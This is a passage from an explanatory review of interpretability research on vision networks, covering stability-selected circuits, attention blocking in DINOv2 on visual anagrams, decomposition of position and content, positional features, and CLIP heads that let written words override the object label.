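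Their remedy is to repeat the search on many random subsets of the photographs and to keep only the units that turn up consistently. If $p$ is the probability of leaving out each photograph and $\tau$ is the required level of agreement between searches, the decision on a unit survives any $r$ additions, removals or replacements, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

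With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, for example, $r$ is 5. In the circuit for African crocodiles, this kept a unit for teeth and dropped one for birds. The resulting circuits were smaller and up to 56% more accurate on unusual images.

Stability removes accidental cues, such as a bird that appears in a few of the pictures, but not cues that appear in nearly all of them. Almost every photograph of a Samoyed contains white fur, so a stable circuit for Samoyeds could still consist mostly of fur detectors.

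### Whether shape units decide the label

InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves and to some arrangements of parts, yet it classified most cue-conflict images by texture rather than shape. Like the shape information that probes found in ResNet-50, these units may have little influence on the label the network assigns.

The removal of the head-and-neck unit is the closest thing to a test of such influence, but it involved animals with their normal coats, so it doesn't show what happens when shape and texture disagree. *Zoom In* reports no experiment on that case, but one could show the network the cat with elephant skin, silence its curve and head detectors, and measure the change in the score for "cat". A large drop would mean that shape had been contributing to the score but was outweighed by the skin texture. If the score hardly changed, the detectors would be contributing little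 to the answer, however well they respond to curves and heads.

Superposition would make the result harder to interpret. Silencing 4e:55 would remove evidence for cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, so a change in the label could come from losing any of the three. A cleaner experiment would remove a single direction found by a sparse autoencoder and leave the rest of each unit's activity unchanged.

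## Tracing how vision transformers combine parts, and where they err

Silencing one unit of InceptionV1 can remove evidence for cats and cars at the same time. Vision transformers allow a cleaner kind of experiment because only attention moves information between patches, while the transformer's small networks process each patch's vector alone. In a convolutional network, the filters that combine features also spread information across the image, so researchers can't stop the spreading without disabling the filters.

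Each layer runs several comparisons in parallel, each called an *attention head*. For every pair of patches $p$ and $q$, a head computes a match score $s_{pq}$, which softmax turns into a weight. Leaving $q$ out of the softmax for $p$ sets that weight to zero and blocks the path from $q$ to $p$. If a patch draws on three others with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the third changes the first two weights to 0.625 and 0.375. The network's trained weights stay the same, so any change in its answer must come from blocking the path.

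### Blocking attention between patches

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* uses this method to test how far apart patches must communicate for a model to solve anagrams, in which the same 16 squares form two different animals. It compares DINOv2-B/14, a good anagram solver, with the supervised ViT-B/16, a poor one.

DINOv2-B/14 divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. The team altered attention at one stage of the network at a time. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, counted along rows and columns, and in the other, only to patches further away. The class token, from which the answer comes, could still attend to every patch in both conditions. The team measured the Configural Shape Score and the cosine similarity between the altered class token and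 the normal one, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction.

DINOv2's score collapsed and its class token changed greatly when only near patches were available, but both hardly changed when only distant patches were available. The restriction to near patches had the largest effect in the middle layers and a smaller one in early or late layers, so the results form a U shape when plotted against depth. The team infers that early layers process patches locally, middle layers reinterpret them using the rest of the image, and late layers collect the results. The restriction to near patches mattered less in the supervised ViT-B/16.

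The class token could still collect information from every patch, so the collapse shows that collecting it is not enough to recognize the anagrams. A model that only pooled evidence from separate patches, as a BagNet does, would have been unaffected when the patches stopped exchanging information. DINOv2 evidently changes what each patch's vector represents according to what is elsewhere in the picture, and its answers on anagrams depend on that change.

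The near and distant conditions remove very different numbers of patches, though. A patch and its neighbours within two steps make up at most 13 of the 256 patches, so the first condition removes about 95% of the sources and the second only about 5%. Some of the damage may come from the number of sources removed rather than their distance. A fairer comparison would limit each patch to 13 distant sources instead of 13 near ones.

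"Distant" also covers short distances. Two steps are 28 pixels, and each square of an anagram is 64 pixels wide before cropping, so many of the blocked links run between patches of the same square. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs links longer than 28 pixels, but not whether it needs the link between a wolf's head and its hind legs. Repeating it with a series of larger radii could answer that.

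### From shared pieces to shared category

Convolutional networks have no attention to block, so the team also compared internal activity, which is possible with any network design. They used three kinds of image pair, with 60 pairs of each. An anagram pair uses the same pieces to show different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant. The second kind shows the same two animals made from different pieces. The third shows one animal in both images, also made from different pieces. A layer's activity should be most similar across anagram pairs if it depends on the pieces, or across pairs of the third kind if it depends on which animal the pieces form.

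In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, a language-aligned transformer that solves 78% of the anagrams, the similarity between two pictures' representations depends mostly on whether they share pieces. Just past the middle of the network, pictures of the same animal become more similar than pictures of different animals, and in the late layers they are more similar than the anagram pairs. By the end, a wolf and an elephant made from the same squares are no more similar than a wolf and an elephant made from different ones. In ResNet-50, similarity still depends mostly on shared pieces in the final layers, and a shared category adds only a little.

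The team used the comparison to calculate two measures for each model. The influence of the pieces is how much more similar pictures of different animals are when they share pieces, and the influence of the category is how much more similar pictures are when they show the same animal. At the last layer, the Configural Shape Score correlates at −0.70 with the influence of the pieces and 0.80 with the influence of the category.

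The second correlation is expected because a model that names the animals correctly must end up representing them differently. The DINOv2 results are more informative because those models were trained without labels, so nothing in their training directly required them to group pictures by category. Across several versions of DINOv2, the correlations were even stronger, at −0.86 and 0.94. The layer-by-layer curves also show where the change occurs, which the scores can't. In EVA-CLIP, it occurs near the depth at which blocking attention did the most harm in DINOv2. This agreement is only suggestive because it compares two different models.

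### Separating position from content

To tell a wolf from an elephant when both images are made of the same squares, a transformer has to combine what each patch shows with where the patch is. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), by a group at Harvard, provides a way to measure how much of the information exchanged between patches concerns content and how much concerns position. Doshi and colleagues later combined this analysis with the anagram experiments in a single account of how models come to recognise whole objects.

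The method first splits the vector $h_p(x)$ of patch $p$ in image $x$ into three parts:

$$h_p(x) = \mu + m_p + c_p(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all images and positions in that layer. The position part $m_p$ is the average over all images at position $p$, minus $\mu$. The content part $c_p(x)$ is what remains after subtracting both $\mu$ and $m_p$. Suppose one number in the vector averages 2 overall and 5 in the top left corner, and its value there is 9 for one photograph. Its position part is then 3 and its content part is 4.

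The second step takes apart the match score. An attention head multiplies the two patches' vectors by learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ before comparing them, and the comparison depends only on the product $W = W_Q W_K^{\top}$. Singular value decomposition, a standard method of linear algebra, rewrites this matrix as a sum of independent channels, which the paper calls modes:

$$s_{pq} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,h_p^{\top} W h_q = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i \sigma_i\,(h_p\cdot u_i)(v_i\cdot h_q)$$

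Mode $i$ raises the score when the first vector lies along the direction $u_i$ and the second along $v_i$. The number $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the mode, and $d$ is a scaling constant. The directions $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_i$, which is why the method is called bi-orthogonal.

Replacing each vector with its three parts splits every mode into terms that link content with content, content with position, position with position, and so on. A content-content term might be large for an eye and a snout wherever they are in the picture. A content-position term might be large for a snout and any patch in the lower half.

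The group applied this method to 5,000 ImageNet photographs in two 12-layer models, DINOv2-B/14 and a supervised ViT-B/16. In both, terms involving content accounted for most of the match scores' energy, a measure based on the squared size of the terms. Links between content and position accounted for a larger share of the energy in DINOv2 than in the supervised model. DINOv2's interactions were also spread over many modes, while the supervised model's were concentrated in a few. Most modes and heads specialised in one kind of link.

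The two models differed more in their position parts. In DINOv2, neighbouring patches had neighbouring position vectors at every depth, and together these vectors formed a roughly flat sheet, like the image grid. In the supervised model, the sheet had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. Linear probes could still read some position from it, but less accurately than from DINOv2 in layers 5 to 8. The content parts changed steadily from layer to layer in DINOv2 and much less in the supervised model. The paper's interpretation is that the supervised model slightly sharpens its representation of an eye, while DINOv2 comes to represent the eye as part of a particular face.

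This fits the anagram results well. The supervised model loses much of its map of the image before or during the middle layers, where DINOv2 depends most on exchanges between patches. But the explanation rests on comparing two models that also differ in their training images and patch size, and the paper does not test it by flattening DINOv2's map and counting the anagrams it then fails. The label "content" can also mislead, because it covers everything that varies between photographs, including information such as "on the left side of the dog", since dogs stand in different places. The check that probes can't read position from the content parts is weaker than it seems, because subtracting the average at each position removes nearly everything a linear probe could use.

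### Features for rows and columns

In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) intervened on position in transformers that add a learned position vector to each patch once, at the start, as the original design does. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found 3,840 features in the activity entering the third layer, of which only about 20 encoded position. In the main model, nearly all of these position features each responded to a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together the bands covered the grid like map coordinates.

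To find out whether the model uses these coordinates, the team moved the positional features between patches of the same photograph. A patch showing an ear might then carry the coordinates of a patch at the bottom of the picture, although no pixel had moved. As a control, they replaced each patch's positional features with those of the patch in the same place in another photograph, which kept the encoded position the same. The control lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Scrambling the coordinates lowered it by 24.8, 24.2 and 31.4 points more than the control did in the three models with a classifier. In one example, scrambling changed the label of a coffee pot to "water jug".

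This is much stronger evidence than a probe's success, because the team chose the features by where on the grid they respond and only then tested their effect on the answer. It also rules out the idea that such transformers label photographs from their patches without using the patches' positions. It does not show that they use global shape, because a model that only joins adjacent patches into an ear or a wheel rim also has to represent which patches are adjacent, and scrambled coordinates would disrupt that too. Deleting the features did less harm than scrambling them, so part of the loss from scrambling seems to come from false positions rather than missing ones.

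The 20 features don't contain all of the positional information either. After the team deleted them, a probe could identify a patch's exact position 23% of the time, down from 99.7%. When the team restored the part of the activity that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, the probe's accuracy rose to between 57% and 93%, depending on the model.

Transformers with rotary positions work differently. They add nothing to the patches, but rotate pairs of numbers in the two vectors being compared. If $R(\theta)$ stands for a rotation by the angle $\theta$, and the patches are in rows $r_p$ and $r_q$, then one such pair contributes

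$$\big(R(\theta r_p)\,a\big)\cdot\big(R(\theta r_q)\,b\big) = a\cdot R\big(\theta(r_q-r_p)\big)\,b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the pairs of numbers before rotation. The result depends only on how many rows separate the patches. Other pairs do the same for columns. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the row rotations, probes in the fifth layer could no longer read the row but could still read the column fairly well.

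These models apply the rotations in every layer, so they can rebuild a lost spatial map. When the team switched off all rotations in the first six layers but left them on in the last six, the final layer recovered 50–71% of the spatial structure that it would otherwise have lost. Models with learned position vectors recovered nothing after the team deleted their positional features, because no later layer adds position information again.

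Rotary positions give the middle layers new information about where each patch is, which the ordinary model has largely lost by then. This may explain why the ViT-B/16 with rotary positions solved about twice as many anagrams as the ordinary version. The explanation is a guess, because Mannes and colleagues measured accuracy on photographs, not anagrams.

One of their results also gives a reason to be cautious about probes. When they switched off the rotations in a hybrid model with both kinds of position encoding, its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%, yet a probe could read each patch's position slightly better than before. The model still contained the position information but could not use it to make up for the missing rotations.

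### When CLIP names the written word

Researchers have traced one error of transformers to particular components. If the word "goose" appears on a photograph of a cat, CLIP may label the picture "goose". Goh and colleagues described this weakness in 2021 in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of units in CLIP that respond to the same idea in a photograph, a drawing or a written word. Such a unit could explain the error, because either the object or its written name can activate it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that Goh and colleagues found that a handwritten label stuck to an object could change CLIP's answer, and that added words lowered accuracy by an average of 26% in a later benchmark of 99 vision language models.

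CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the web, where words in a picture often predict the caption well. Written words are therefore a shortcut, like the leopard's spots, but to read them a model has to recognise small shapes (the letters) rather than a texture.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where in the network a word written on an image enters the model's answer. They wrote a wrong category name at a random spot on each photograph, then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose abruptly, ending above 99% in all five models. The attention layers added object and word information to the class token, while the MLP layers between them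 tended to reduce it.

The team then put text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each attention head, how much of the class token's attention to patches went to the text. Most heads showed no preference for it. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. In the smallest model, the word became readable only after the layers containing these heads. The head with the highest score also reacted to some ordinary photographs, which contained watermarks or copyright notices.

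A head that concentrates on text might still have no effect on the label, so Hufe and colleagues changed how much the chosen heads could pass on. They fixed the weight that the class token gives to itself at $\alpha$ and shrank its weights on the patches to fit:

$$a'_{\text{class}} = \alpha, \qquad a'_q = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_q}{\sum_r a_r}$$

where the sum runs over the patches. At $\alpha = 1$ the heads take in nothing from the picture. As $\alpha$ rose, the written word became less probable and the object more so, and lowering it had the opposite effect. Removing the heads' contribution to the class token entirely raised accuracy on the photographs with wrong words by 17 to 22 points, at a cost of less than one point on ordinary photographs. This took at most a tenth of each model's heads.

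The team had picked the heads partly by checking which removals helped on such photographs, so improvement on that kind of image was expected. Better evidence comes from three other sets of photographs with real written labels, where accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. The remedy also helped a CLIP-based model that classifies skin lesions and had lost up to 22 points when text appeared in the image.

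In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified such heads without labelled photographs. They trained a sparse network related to an autoencoder on the output of each head and looked at which images activated its features. Images that activate an object feature resemble one another. For example, they may all show Siamese cats. Images that activate a text feature have little in common except similar lettering. One score measures this resemblance, and a second measures how much a feature's activity depends on patches that contain text. In late layers, the two scores largely agreed on which heads process text.

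The table shows how accurately CLIP named the object, averaged over five models. The three middle columns are for collections of photographs with real written labels, and the last column is for ImageNet photographs to which an image editor added words.

| Intervention | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
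| Heads found by Hufe and colleagues' method | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Heads found by resemblance of images | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads found by dependence on text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The advantage over the earlier method is probably smaller than the table suggests. Hufe and colleagues themselves reported higher averages of 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the three collections of real labels, after using more data to choose the heads. Liu and colleagues also searched only the last fifth of each network, so their results don't show that text processing is confined to it. In another version, they suppressed a head only when its output was stronger than it usually is for pictures without text. This reduced the average drop on ordinary photographs to 0.2 or 0.3 points, but also lost some of the gain on photographs with words.

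Both studies bear on the latency problem, the possibility that a network registers an object but bases its answer on something else. When CLIP labels the cat "goose" and then labels it "cat" after a few attention heads stop passing on the text, the evidence for the cat must already have been in the network. A probe could only have suggested this. The intervention doesn't show whether that evidence came from the cat's fur, its form or both, because the photograph still contains both.

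The chosen heads don't account for the whole error. With them removed, Hufe and colleagues' five models still scored 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet photographs with a wrong word than on the same kind of photographs without one. Words covering part of the object may cause some of that gap, but the text may also affect the answer through other parts of the model.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced how CLIP and DINOv2 process icons for abstract ideas, such as a face with flames for "angry". In CLIP, icons that consisted mainly of the written word followed a distinct path, from features for strokes and colours to features for text. This shift was much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions. When the researchers added noise to the features that carried half of the traced influence, the correct answer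 typically became about seven times less probable. Icons are much simpler than photographs, however, and a language model named the features, so the paths are best treated as approximate.

### Editing single features

Removing an attention head removes everything it carries. A sparse autoencoder allows a smaller change. If $h$ is a patch's activity, $z_i$ the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, researchers can change the strength to $z_i'$ and add back the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The new activity is then

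$$h' = h + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

so everything apart from the chosen feature stays the same. Mannes and colleagues took the same precaution when they moved positional features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used such edits to test what features do. In CLIP, they selected the wing of a blue jay and found a feature that responded to blue feathers in other photographs. When they suppressed this feature, a classifier trained on CLIP's activity changed its prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, they suppressed a feature for sand in a beach scene. A classifier that labels each patch then labeled the sand "earth" or "water", and its labels for the rest of the picture barely changed.

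These edits are more precise than silencing a polysemantic unit, and the changes they produce make sense. But Stevens and colleagues present them mainly as individual examples, chosen through an interactive tool, so it is unclear how often an edit works as intended. Both examples also concern colour or surface. Suppressing blue feathers shows that colour can decide between two similar birds, but not which features led the classifier to narrow the choice to a jay or a nutcracker.

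*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes closer to showing how vision transformers represent shape. The researchers trained autoencoders on every layer of a supervised transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. They found detectors for curves at different angles, like those in InceptionV1, and features for positions. In one circuit, contrast detectors feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. In another, narrow position features combine into broader ones and help activate a feature for the left side of an object.

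Researchers have traced how a supervised ViT-B/16 recognised a Granny Smith apple. Features for green dominated the first layers. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6 and for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combined colour and shape, and it largely determined the answer. This is one of the few times researchers have followed a shape cue through a transformer to a label, although roundness is about the simplest global shape and the green colour also contributed.

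The same method exposed an unwanted cue. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the circuit for "freight car" combined features for graffiti, containers and wheels. For each of seven categories with known misleading cues, the researchers deleted one feature that responded to such a cue. They then measured how reliably the model scored real examples of a category above pictures containing only the misleading cue, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all of a category's training photographs reached 0.917.

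### The missing circuit

The Granny Smith circuit still does not fully explain how the model gets from pixels to a shape-based answer. To keep the circuits readable, the method skips the attention layers and averages each feature over all patches. It can show that a feature for roundness follows features for green, but not which patches exchanged information to establish that the outline was round. These simplifications may lose little for an apple, but for an anagram they would remove the positions of the squares, which are what needs explaining.

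The other methods have complementary gaps. Blocking attention preserves the positions of the patches, but it cuts thousands of links without identifying the features they carry. Bi-orthogonal decomposition describes what determines the match scores, and so which patches draw on which, but not what information passes between them or how it affects the label. The studies of written words give the most complete account so far of any error in this section, because they identify the responsible heads and change the answer by suppressing them. No comparable set of heads is known for the error on the cat with elephant skin.

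To explain more fully how DINOv2 represents shape, researchers could start with an anagram pair it solves, such as the wolf and the elephant. They would look for middle-layer features that are active for the wolf but not the elephant, then for the attention heads and pairs of distant patches that produce those features. If blocking only the attention links between those patches made the model fail on the wolf, but blocking the same number of other links did not, they would have found part of the circuit that depends on how the parts are arranged.
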